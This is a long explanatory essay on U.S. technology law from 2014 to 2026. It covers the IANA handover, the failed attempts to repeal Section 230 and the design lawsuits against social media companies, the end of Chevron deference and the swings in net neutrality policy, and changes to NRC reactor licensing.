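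The groups responsible for numerical addresses and technical codes finished their proposals by January 2015, since they already had their own agreements with ICANN. Names were harder because ICANN both made the policy and kept the records, with only NTIA overseeing it. A working group of 19 members and 115 other participants argued over whether to create an outside overseer, then compromised on a new ICANN subsidiary that would do the work under contract. NTIA had to extend its existing contract by a year, to 30 September 2016. The whole process took more than 600 meetings and calls.

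Republicans in Congress tried to slow or stop the handover. In 2014 and 2015 they attached clauses to spending laws that barred NTIA from using any money to give up its role. The later clause applied only through September 2016. The House also voted 378 to 25 for a bill to give Congress time to review the final plan, but the Senate did not pass it.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the last campaign against the handover. He backed a bill requiring Congress's consent and argued that the change would give authoritarian governments more influence over speech online. He and three other committee leaders also asked GAO whether NTIA was giving away federal property, which the Constitution allows only with Congress's authority. GAO answered on 12 September that the root zone was probably nobody's property. It said the government owned a right to ICANN's services until the contract ended, but letting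 the contract expire would not give any property away. At the end of the month Congress passed a temporary spending law without a new ban on the handover.

Arizona, Texas, Oklahoma and Nevada sued on 28 September, two days before the contract expired. The government replied in NTIA's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2016) that the contract was "largely symbolic" and that no law required it to use its option to extend. Judge George Hanks refused to intervene, finding the states unlikely to win and no substantial threat of irreparable harm, according to Murphy's *Judge says IANA transition suit unlikely to succeed* (2016). The contract expired that night, and the states dropped the case two weeks later, according to Domain Mondo's *IANA Transition* (2016).

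### New checks on ICANN

ICANN's community replaced NTIA's backstop with legal powers of its own. The groups that make up ICANN, including address registries, domain operators, users and governments, can now act together through an association under California law called the Empowered Community. After a process of petition and consultation, it can:

- reject ICANN's budgets, strategic plans and ordinary changes to its bylaws;
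- withhold the approval that ICANN needs to change its fundamental bylaws;
- remove one director or the whole board;
- start an independent review that binds ICANN;
- overrule the board on reviews of the IANA functions, including on whether to separate them from ICANN's subsidiary.

Governments advise ICANN through a committee. If the governments all agree on advice, the board must look for a solution acceptable to both sides, but it can reject the advice by a 60 percent vote. Governments have no say when the community decides whether to challenge a board action that followed their advice.

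### Ten years of predictions

The four states warned in the State of Arizona's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2016) that ICANN might delete .gov, give it to somebody else, or charge new fees that the states would end up paying. None of this happened. The federal government still runs .gov, and since 2021 it has given .gov names to states and towns free of charge.

The states and Cruz also expected foreign governments to gain influence, and the evidence on this is more mixed. In 2014, while NTIA still had its role, ICANN refused to give Amazon the domain .amazon because South American governments objected. In 2019, after Amazon had won an independent review, ICANN approved its application despite the same governments' objections. In 2022, ICANN refused Ukraine's request to remove Russia's domains. But in 2018, a European privacy law led ICANN to hide the names of most people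 who register domains, a change American officials disliked. That law would have applied to companies serving Europeans even if NTIA had kept its contract.

Supporters of the handover predicted that it would weaken the case for UN control. It removed one of Russia and China's arguments, but both countries were still calling for a larger role for states in 2022. Governments have not taken over the system, though nobody can say how successful the two countries would have been if NTIA had kept its role.

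The technical work has continued without serious trouble. In *Key change* (September 2026), Branscombe described preparations to replace the root zone's main security key and expected most people never to notice. ICANN's latest expansion round attracted 1,615 applications for new top-level domains, according to CircleID's *The TLD Fight Is On*.

ICANN's accountability has faced harder tests. CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* argues that applicants can win a ruling against ICANN and still not get the domain they wanted. The applicants for .xxx and .amazon did eventually get theirs. In 2020 ICANN blocked the sale of the .org registry to a private equity firm, but only after California's attorney general, who supervises the state's charities, had urged it to. The community has not used its power to remove the board.

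### Why this role could end

NTIA could end its role by letting the contract expire. To prevent that, opponents needed either a law that President Obama would sign or a court order extending the contract. Supporters of the Fairness Doctrine faced a similar problem in 1987, after the FCC decided to drop it. NTIA also had a successor ready in ICANN, which had handled the IANA functions for sixteen years. The handover therefore removed only one step from a familiar process, and nobody lost a business because of it.

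The role lasted eighteen years instead of two because officials kept choosing to extend it. Once they decided to give it up, doing so took about two and a half years. The role's long survival is therefore poor evidence of lock-in.

Getting the role back would be harder. In 2018, under President Trump, NTIA asked the public whether it should "unwind" the handover, but took no action. NTIA no longer has an option to exercise, so it would need ICANN's agreement or a new law.

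In 1998 the White Paper described Verisign's agreement with the government as being in its "ramp down period," but the agreement is still in force. Verisign now maintains the root zone under a contract with ICANN, and the government's agreement mainly limits what Verisign may charge for .com names. In 2012 officials froze the wholesale price at $7.85 a year. In 2018 they allowed increases of up to 7 percent in four of every six years, and by late 2024 the price was $10.26. Law360's *Verisign, ICANN Accused Of Locking In .Com Monopoly* describes a consumer lawsuit alleging that Verisign keeps its monopoly through a financial arrangement with ICANN.

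Under the 2018 terms, the agreement also renews automatically every six years unless the Commerce Department gives notice. It renewed in 2024 and now runs to November 2030. Officials let the IANA contract end by taking no action, but they would have to act to end this agreement.

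## 2016–2026: Section 230 outlasts its opponents in both parties

Section 230 has no end date, so it stays in force until Congress acts. Leading politicians of both parties have called for its repeal since 2016, but they have mostly wanted opposite things in its place. Congress has amended it only once in that time, in 2018. Judges have changed it more, by narrowing the broad reading that began with *Zeran* in 1997.

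### Too much removal or too little

Many conservatives complain that online services remove too much lawful speech, especially their own. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* notes that many liberals think the services leave up too much hate speech and extremism. Section 230 protects a service from most lawsuits over what it removes or leaves up.

Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) of a Senate hearing on 18 March contains both complaints. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, called the big technology companies "the new speech police". Brian Schatz, the senior Democrat, said they used Section 230 as an excuse not to protect users, especially children, from abuse and fraud. Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar who once worked for Google, described a lawsuit in which a Sikh group accused Facebook of silencing it under pressure from the Indian government.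 The court held that Section 230 protected Facebook's decision, a ruling Keller thought legally correct but sad.

### The one amendment

Backpage, a classified advertising site, carried many of the country's advertisements for prostitution, including some for trafficked children. In 2016 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, ruled that Section 230 protected Backpage from a lawsuit by three young women whom traffickers had advertised on the site when they were girls.

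Congress responded with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. The Senate passed it 97 to 2, and President Trump signed it in April 2018. Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, was one of the two senators who voted against it. FOSTA allows some trafficking victims to sue online services and lets states prosecute services for conduct that breaks federal trafficking law. The act also makes it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution.

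The evidence on FOSTA's effects is mostly discouraging. Federal agents used older laws, which Section 230 had never limited, to seize Backpage five days before Trump signed the Act. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that prosecutors had charged the new crime in only one case, and that no court had awarded damages under the Act's civil provision. Much of the market had moved to sites based abroad, which made evidence harder to get. Craigslist had closed its personals section within days of the Senate vote. In a 2020 survey by the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling, most of those who worked online said their finances had become less secure, though the sample was small and self-selected.

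Courts also read the exception narrowly. In a 2022 case against Reddit, the Ninth Circuit held that victims must show that the website's own conduct broke the criminal law on trafficking, not just that traffickers had used the site. FOSTA is therefore good evidence that Congress can change the text of Section 230, but weaker evidence that the change helped victims much.

### Two presidents fail to repeal it

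Joe Biden said in January 2020, while running for president, that Congress should revoke Section 230 immediately. That May, two days after Twitter attached fact-checking links to his posts about postal voting, Trump signed an executive order telling the NTIA to ask the FCC to interpret the law more narrowly. The FCC's chairman promised in October to take up the request but never did, and Biden revoked the order in 2021. Trump had tried to change the rule through the FCC, which is how the Fairness Doctrine ended, but it was doubtful that the FCC had authority to reinterpret Section 230.

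In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230. The House overrode him by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. Members were voting on the whole bill, so the result shows only that few of them were willing to delay it to get Section 230 repealed.

Other members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills. The table gives the main ones, with FOSTA for comparison.

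| Proposal | What it would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FOSTA, 2018 | Allow some claims and prosecutions over sex trafficking | Became law |
| Ending Support for Internet Censorship Act, 2019 | Make large services prove political neutrality to keep their protection | No committee vote |
| EARN IT Act, 2020, 2022 and 2023 | Allow more claims over child sexual abuse material | Passed in committee three times, with no vote in the full Senate |
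| PACT Act, 2020, 2021 and 2023 | Require services to remove material that a court has found illegal | No committee vote |
| SAFE TECH Act, 2021 | End protection for paid content and for several kinds of claim | No committee vote |
| House draft, 2024 | End Section 230 after 31 December 2025 | One hearing |
| Graham's sunset bill, 2025 | End Section 230 two years after enactment | No committee vote by March 2026 |

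The last bill came from Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, and Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years* counted nine co-sponsors from both parties. Two of the co-sponsors sat on the committee that held the March hearing. Most of the senators who spoke there criticised Section 230 but did not support repealing it. Cruz, who had once called for total repeal, now said he was concerned that services would remove even more speech to protect themselves from lawsuits.

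Congress has found it easier to add new rules beside Section 230 than to amend it. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which Cruz led with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, requires services to remove, within 48 hours of a valid request, sexual images posted without the subject's consent. This is the kind of notice system Kenneth Zeran wanted for libel, but it applies only to these images. Cruz pointed out at the hearing that Congress had created it without amending Section 230.

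Congress had still not passed broader bills on children's safety by late 2026. The two chambers disagreed over whether social media companies should owe young users a "duty of care", according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). In August a Senate committee approved four bills, after the House had passed a rival package that several senators called "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). By mid-November senators hoped to attach online safety legislation to the annual defence bill instead, as Mollenkamp reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, including Graham's.

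### How a law that 92 senators dislike can survive

Widespread dislike of a law may not be enough to change it. In a hypothetical Senate of 100 members, 47 want online services to remove less content, 45 want them to remove more, and 8 are satisfied with the present law. A bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so neither of the two larger groups can change the law on its own.

Consider a hypothetical Senate in which 47 members want platforms to remove less content, 45 want them to remove more, and 8 are satisfied with Section 230. Although 92 senators dislike the law, neither side can reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Even with the support of all 8 satisfied senators, a bill to reduce removal would get only 55 votes, and a bill to increase it only 53.

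Abolishing the filibuster would not help either side much. Only 8 senators like the present law best, but it is everyone else's second choice, so it beats either alternative in a straight vote. It wins by 53 to 47 against less removal, with the support of the senators who want more. Against more removal it wins by 55 to 45, because the senators who want less would rather keep the present law.

The 92 would not unite behind repeal either, unless both groups expected it to bring them closer to what they want. If services would respond to repeal by deleting anything risky, as Cruz fears, the 47 should vote against it.

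### What a sunset clause would change

Graham's bill would end Section 230 after two years unless Congress acted. Technology companies can now keep the law in place by blocking bills, but under the sunset they would need Congress to pass one. Supporters of a sunset hope this would make the companies negotiate.

Suppose the invented Senate has passed a sunset clause and the law is about to expire. The 47 now fear mass deletion and join the 8 in voting to renew the law, but their 55 votes are five short of the 60 they need. The 45 can let the law expire, or demand new duties to remove harmful material in return for their votes. The power to block has passed from the law's defenders to some of its opponents. But the sunset clause would also have needed 60 votes, and the 47 had good reason to vote against it.

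The main objection is that Congress might not agree on a replacement before the deadline. Courts would then have to work out the liability of online services again, perhaps from the CompuServe and Prodigy rulings and the varying laws of fifty states. Keller predicted years or decades of uncertainty that today's giants could survive but their smaller rivals could not. Her example was Veoh, a video site similar to YouTube, which won a copyright lawsuit but went bankrupt in the process. Services might also start deleting posts before the deadline, to be safe.

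Schatz noted that Congress reauthorises the Federal Aviation Administration every five years, even though flying changes much less than the internet. Regular review is less risky for the agency because almost everybody wants it to continue. Members of Congress who disagree about Section 230 might not agree on what should survive a review.

### Lobbying, the Constitution and second thoughts

Lobbying may also help explain the law's survival. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, called Section 230 a "critical legal firewall" before the March hearing. FOSTA passed after the Internet Association, which represented Facebook and Google, dropped its opposition to the Senate's version. This suggests that large companies can delay a bill but may stop resisting once they expect to lose. Lobbying does not explain why the law's critics cannot agree.

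The First Amendment rules out much of what both groups want. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent challenges to Florida and Texas content moderation laws back to the lower courts. But Techdirt's *In Content Moderation Cases, Supreme Court Says ‘Try Again’* (2024) emphasises that the Court treated moderation as protected speech. A federal law forcing services to carry more posts would therefore be hard to defend in court. Much hateful or false speech is also lawful, so Congress cannot order services to remove it, and repealing Section 230 would not create a duty to do so. But the Constitution does not require the protection that *Zeran* gave to services that know they are carrying a libel.

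Some politicians may also think the law works better than they admit. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who sues social media companies on behalf of bereaved families, told the March hearing that Section 230 "remains an important protection" and asked Congress to restore what he sees as its original meaning. Keller said of the law what Churchill said of democracy, that it is the worst option apart from all the others.

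Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, offered a theory closer to lock-in. He called Section 230 a law that determines who governs an industry, and argued that the first such law often becomes the last because it also determines who has the power to resist corrections. The industry grew under Section 230's protection and now defends it. But Congress voted overwhelmingly to amend the law in 2018, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of his claim.

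Disagreement and fear of what would follow repeal seem to best explain why Congress has not repealed the whole law. Lobbying probably matters more for narrower bills, though civil liberties groups also opposed the EARN IT Act because they feared it would discourage encryption.

### The Supreme Court avoids the question

In November 2015 Islamic State gunmen in Paris killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student. Her family sued Google, arguing that YouTube had helped the group by recommending its videos. Lower courts rejected the claims, mostly under Section 230, and the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the law covers a service's recommendations.

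In May 2023 the Supreme Court sent *Gonzalez v. Google* back to the lower court without ruling on Section 230. It decided in a related case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that similar accusations did not amount to aiding terrorism, and the Gonzalez family's complaint seemed likely to fail for the same reason. The Court had avoided ruling on the scarcity rationale for regulating broadcasting in much the same way in 2012.

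The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, took up the question the next year in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, had died after trying a "blackout challenge" from a video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The judges reasoned from *Moody* that if choosing and arranging posts is a company's own speech, a recommendation is TikTok's speech too. Section 230 protects a service only for information that others provide, so it did not bar claims over the recommendation.

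The argument has an obvious weakness, because a newspaper editor who picks a reader's letter is also exercising free speech, yet the letter still comes from the reader. Congress wrote Section 230 so that companies could make such choices without becoming liable as publishers. Other courts have continued to protect recommendations. The Fourth Circuit did so in 2025, in a suit against Meta by the daughter of a pastor murdered by a gunman at a church in Charleston. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal.

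### Suing over the design

Other plaintiffs have avoided the issue of recommendations by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a crash blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said encouraged young people to drive dangerously. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because Snap had built the filter itself and the claim did not depend on what any user had posted.

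Under the Ninth Circuit's test, Section 230 bars a claim if the company could meet the duty it allegedly broke only by monitoring users' posts. The test does not bar a claim based on a duty to make accounts easy to delete, since a company can meet that duty without reading any posts.

Features such as endless scrolling are harder to classify. Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed against a Nevada ruling, compares them to a newspaper's decisions about how many articles to print and which to put on the front page. In another case, Meta argued that the plaintiff had been addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). An endless feed of dull posts would harm few people. But a given set of posts may do more harm when a company chooses to deliver them to a child without a stopping point.

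In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The same month, another jury ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million for misleading users about safety and enabling child sexual exploitation, according to Insurance Journal's *US Supreme Court Denies Meta’s Challenge to Vermont Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* (2026). In April, Massachusetts's highest court allowed that state's case to go ahead.

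A federal trial of claims by 29 states began in Oakland in August. It ended the following week, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the payment equals about a month's revenue. Meta also agreed to daily time limits for children, no push notifications during school hours, age checks and stronger parental controls. Congress was still debating whether to require such changes across the industry. The states' case also rested on deception and the collection of children's data, so a narrower reading of Section 230 was not the only reason it succeeded. Because the parties settled, no appeals court will review how the trial judge applied Section 230 to each feature.

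Section 230 still defeats many lawsuits. In May the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that protected X, formerly Twitter, from several claims over child pornography on its service (Mealey's, *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA*, 2026). In its petition, Meta counts eight courts on its side of the dispute over design claims and four against. Meta has reason to stress the conflict because it wants the Supreme Court to step in, but courts have clearly reached different answers. Meta filed a second petition, against the Massachusetts ruling, later in August (MLex, 2026).

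### Immunity from suit and a defence to liability

Early dismissal had saved services much of the cost of litigation, but a decision in August 2026 made that saving less certain.

Suppose a restaurant owner sues a review site over a customer's false review, and the judge wrongly refuses to dismiss the case. If Section 230 gives the site *immunity from suit*, it has a right not to face a trial. A trial would destroy that right, so the site can appeal at once. If Section 230 is only a *defence to liability*, it protects the site from being held liable but not from a trial. The site must normally hand over documents, question witnesses and go through the trial, and can appeal only after the final judgment. Even if it wins, it could spend years and a great deal of money on the case.

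Meta had appealed midway through the social media cases, claiming immunity from suit. On 10 August three Ninth Circuit judges rejected the claim in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). They required a clear promise from Congress that no trial would occur, and found none in Section 230. Congress had made such promises in other laws, including one that spares certain charities the "cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial" in antitrust cases. Meta cited a clause in Section 230 that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws, but the judges read it as a rule about which law prevails. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016, and no other appeals court had directly decided the question.

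EFF called the result absurd. It quoted the *Roommates.com* decision, in which a larger panel of the same court wrote that Section 230 should spare websites "costly and protracted legal battles". EFF warned that small services would delete lawful posts to avoid those costs. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the law's real value is early dismissal, and that courts have weakened the law while Congress talked about repealing it. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs, stresses the opposite danger, that defendants could prolong a case by appealing each ruling separately.

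Techdirt's headline overstates the ruling's effect. A judge can still dismiss a weak case at the start, and a service can still ask for permission to appeal early. The ruling matters when a judge gets the first decision wrong, or when the law is unclear, as it now is for product design. More than 3,000 lawsuits could then move forward. Meta can afford to defend itself, but a small forum may settle a case it would have won.

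### Text that an AI system writes

Section 230 does not protect a company for information it helped create or develop. Carson argued at the March hearing that the law therefore does not protect a company for what its chatbot writes. The user supplies a prompt, but the company designs the model, chooses its training data and adjusts its behaviour. Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the law, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. During the *Gonzalez* argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a system that composes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's material.

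The argument for protection is that a model learns from text other people wrote and responds to a user's request, somewhat as a search engine does. This argument is weak when a chatbot invents a claim, such as that a restaurant poisoned its customers, because no other person provided that information. It is stronger if the chatbot accurately quotes a customer's false review and names its source. A summary falls between the two, because the system may turn a cautious complaint into a flat accusation. Under the *Roommates.com* test, a court would ask whether the company had contributed materially to what made the statement unlawful. If a user posts the invented claim on a review site run by another company, that site should keep its usual protection.

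AI companies did not rely on Section 230 in two early cases. In 2025, OpenAI defeated a defamation suit in Georgia on ordinary libel grounds. ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, did not raise Section 230 when it asked a court to dismiss a suit over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old user.

Carson wants Congress to exclude chatbots explicitly before lower courts extend the law to them. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to do so in June 2023. That December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but Cruz objected.

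## 2005–2026: The same statutes are applied differently to internet access and reactors

Agencies are the first to interpret most technology laws, though not Section 230. From 1984 to 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's interpretation of an unclear law if it was reasonable. Under that rule, the FCC changed its position three times in nine years on how the Communications Act applies to internet access. Reactor licensing has also changed since 2024, partly through a new law but more through presidential orders and the rules that followed.

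### Deference to agencies, and its end

The Supreme Court established the rule in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act required a permit for any large new "stationary source" of pollution in areas with dirty air. President Carter's officials had counted each major piece of factory equipment as a source. President Reagan's officials counted the whole factory as one source, so a company could install a new boiler without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere in the factory. The justices held that a court should accept any reasonable answer from the agency unless Congress had already answered the precise question. Justice Stevens wrote that officials who serve an elected president should make such policy choices because judges are not accountable to voters.

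The Court abandoned the *Chevron* rule in June 2024, in a fisheries case called *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. By six votes to three, it held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it since. Congress may still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate". Chief Justice Roberts objected that *Chevron* had let agencies change course even when Congress gave them no power to do so. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that judges were taking over decisions that Congress would have wanted experts to make.

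### Internet access changes category

Since 1996 the Communications Act has distinguished two kinds of service. A *telecommunications service* carries a customer's information without changing it, as a telephone line does. Its provider is a common carrier, which must charge reasonable prices and may not discriminate unfairly between customers. An *information service* lets people store, retrieve or process information, and the FCC has much less power over it. Internet access has features of both, because the provider carries data and also looks up domain names and may supply email.

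The category determines whether the FCC can require net neutrality, which bars internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites or charging them for faster delivery.

In 2002 a Republican FCC classed internet access over cable as an information service. The Supreme Court upheld the decision six to three in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005). Justice Thomas found the word "offering" in the statute ambiguous. He reasoned that a cable company could offer internet access without separately offering to carry data, just as a car dealer offers cars and not engines or chassis. Justice Scalia replied in dissent that a pizzeria that brings pizzas to customers' homes cannot deny that it offers delivery. The Court also held that an agency could replace a court's earlier reading of a statute with its own, unless the court had found the meaning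 clear.

The next Democratic FCC tried to impose net neutrality while still classifying internet access as an information service. The D.C. Circuit struck down the main rules in 2014 because they treated providers of such a service as common carriers. President Obama then publicly urged the commission to reclassify internet access, and in 2015 it did. The FCC reversed that decision under Trump and restored it under Biden, each time by a 3–2 party-line vote.

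| Decision | Category of internet access | Who decided | President's party | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002, upheld in 2005 | Information (cable only at first) | FCC, then Supreme Court | Republican | 13 years |
| February 2015 | Telecommunications | FCC | Democratic | About 3 years |
| December 2017 | Information | FCC | Republican | 6 years |
| April 2024 | Telecommunications | FCC | Democratic | Never took effect |
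| January 2025 | Information | Sixth Circuit | Democratic | Still in force |

The D.C. Circuit upheld both the 2015 decision and most of the 2017 one, although they contradicted each other, because under *Chevron* it had to decide only whether each was reasonable. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati, reviewed the 2024 decision after *Loper Bright*, so its three judges no longer had to defer to the FCC. The commission argued that websites supply the information and internet providers merely connect people to them. The judges held that providers give customers the capability to retrieve information, which meets the Act's definition of an information service, and struck down the rules. Several advocacy groups that had defended the rules chose not to take the case to the Supreme Court.

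In 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to restore the 2015 rules, and in 2019 the House passed a bill to do so by 232 to 190, but neither chamber took up the other's measure. In *Loper Bright*, Justice Neil Gorsuch used the FCC's reversals as an example of what was wrong with *Chevron*. Thomas had already disowned his *Brand X* opinion in 2020.

The statute and the behavior of internet providers stayed fairly stable, even as changing interpretations of the statute moved providers between official categories. The large companies did not start blocking websites on any scale after the 2017 repeal, possibly because a later FCC could punish them or because of state laws. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit refused to let the FCC ban all state rules on net neutrality, and California has enforced its own since 2021.

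### A criminal law without an agency

Courts do not defer to the government's reading of a criminal statute, so prosecutors never had the benefit of *Chevron*. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 made it a crime to use a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access. Few people had a networked computer when Congress wrote it. As computers spread, the same words came to cover far more people, which is an example of drift. Appeals courts disagreed about whether using permitted access for a forbidden purpose broke the law.

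Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to search a licence-plate database that he was allowed to use only for police work. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who enter files or databases that are closed to them, not people who misuse ones that are open to them. She pointed out that the government's reading could make a criminal of an employee who read the news on an office computer. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas compared Van Buren to a valet who may park a car but takes it for a joyride.

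It took thirty-five years to get one national answer, but reversing it would now take Congress or the Supreme Court, not just a new attorney general. The same is now roughly true of internet access, except that the Sixth Circuit's ruling does not bind other appeals courts.

### What Congress changed about reactors

Reactor licensing depends less on statutory definitions than the regulation of internet access does. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened reactors to private companies, lets the NRC make and rescind rules and decide what an applicant must show. A new majority on the commission can therefore change a great deal without redefining any of the Act's terms.

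Congress has nevertheless passed two important laws. One, from 2019, required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write licensing rules that would suit any type of reactor. The old rules assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions. The NRC finished the new rules, called Part 53, in March 2026, almost two years before the deadline. *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, from the American Nuclear Society, describes them as the first new licensing framework since 1989.

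The second law was the ADVANCE Act, which the Senate passed by 88 votes to 2 and President Biden signed in July 2024. It required the NRC to make its reviews more efficient, create a faster process for new reactors and prepare for very small ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The NRC also had to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* describes this as shifting the agency's mission towards helping the industry deploy reactors, while keeping its commitment to safety. Congress had split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly to separate those two aims, and the ADVANCE Act brought them somewhat closer together.

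### What the president changed

On 23 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise all its regulations within eighteen months. The order also required the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months and to reconsider its radiation standards. An executive order cannot amend the Atomic Energy Act, so the commissioners still had to adopt each rule under their existing powers.

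Trump had already reduced the NRC's independence in writing rules. An earlier order gave the White House up to ninety days to review and change the agency's rules before they became final. Michigan Public (2025) reported that commissioners would vote in private and that the public would see their votes only afterwards. It was unclear how the public would learn that the White House had altered a safety rule.

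In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner. The 1974 law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump alleged none of these. Hanson had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce, according to *How the NRC Lost Its Independence*, an E&E News article reposted by The Jackpot. By mid-July only three of the five seats were filled, and staff numbers had fallen while the agency prepared for a rush of applications (Nuclear News' *NRC confronts "unprecedented position"* (2025)). In January 2026 Trump made Ho Nieh chairman in place of David Wright, whom he had promoted a year earlier (Nuclear News' *NRC updates* (2026)).

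The resulting changes have different legal origins.

| Change | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Mission statement that includes enabling nuclear power | ADVANCE Act |
| Part 53 licensing rules, March 2026 | 2019 law |
| More flexible mandatory hearings, May 2026 | ADVANCE Act and Order 14300 |
| Credit for reactor tests under other departments, October 2026 | Order 14300 |
| Narrower role for the safety advisory committee, due February 2027 | Order 14300 |
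| Conditional expiry dates in some regulations, from December 2025 | A separate order on deregulation |

The last entry comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Sunset Rule* (2025), which applies a sunset clause to the agency's own regulations. The NRC planned to let its rules on assessing what would happen if an aircraft hit a reactor lapse, but soon reversed that plan.

Much larger changes are still proposals. One is a 553-page licensing rule, which Patel (2026) describes in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* as possibly the most consequential in a generation. Another is a further overhaul announced in September. The order's eighteen-month period ended on 23 November 2026.

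### Reactors tested outside the NRC

The energy and defence departments can authorise some reactors without an NRC licence, mainly for research, demonstration and national security, as Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* explains. But the 1974 law requires an NRC licence for a demonstration reactor that supplies a utility or that the Department of Energy runs to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. Whether a start-up's prototype needs a licence can therefore depend on whether it counts as research or as a commercial demonstration. Trump's orders encouraged the departments to authorise more of these projects.

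The NRC's October 2026 rule lets companies use results from those tests when they apply for commercial licenses. Suppose a company tests a small reactor in Idaho under the Department of Energy and then wants to build one beside a factory in Ohio. It may use the Idaho results to show that the cooling system works, but it has to identify every difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, and show that the Ohio plant meets the NRC's requirements.

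The president had asked for more than this in Order 14300. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, he wanted reviewers to look only at risks from the new use, not at those the Department of Energy had already addressed. After 136 public comments, the NRC clarified that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement. It would still evaluate safety independently, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). How independent the reviews are will depend on how closely the staff examine results that the Department of Energy has already accepted.

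### The safety advisory committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a panel of outside experts that advises the NRC on reactor hazards. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission approved a reactor near Detroit despite the committee's doubts and withheld the committee's report from the public. Congress responded the next year by writing the committee into the Atomic Energy Act and requiring it to review certain applications and make its reports public.

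The NRC's regulations later gave the committee more work than the Act required. The committee reviewed applications to extend the licences of old reactors, examined the NRC's safety research every three years, and could start studies of its own. Order 14300 directed the NRC to cut the committee's functions to the legal minimum, and the NRC issued a rule to do so in November 2026.

The rule ends the committee's compulsory review of licence renewals, of which the NRC expects 85, according to an investment newsletter, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026). The committee will concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" safety issues, but the commission can still ask it to review an unusual renewal. The NRC will accept objections until 17 December, and the rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC withdraws it in response to significant ones.

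The figures Gayed takes from the rule do not support his claim that the old reviews were a bottleneck. The NRC expects to save 87.5 hours of review per renewal, about two weeks' work for one person. The saving from dropping the research reviews is much larger, at 73,100 hours. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule in a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The NRC removed requirements that regulators had added to Congress's 1957 requirement, which remains intact, and it could do so without asking Congress.

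### Supporters and critics of the overhaul

Supporters blame regulation for how few reactors the country has built. Only two reactors started operating in nearly forty years under the previous licensing process, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*. Nieh adds that many of the rules date from the first wave of reactors in the 1960s and 1970s.

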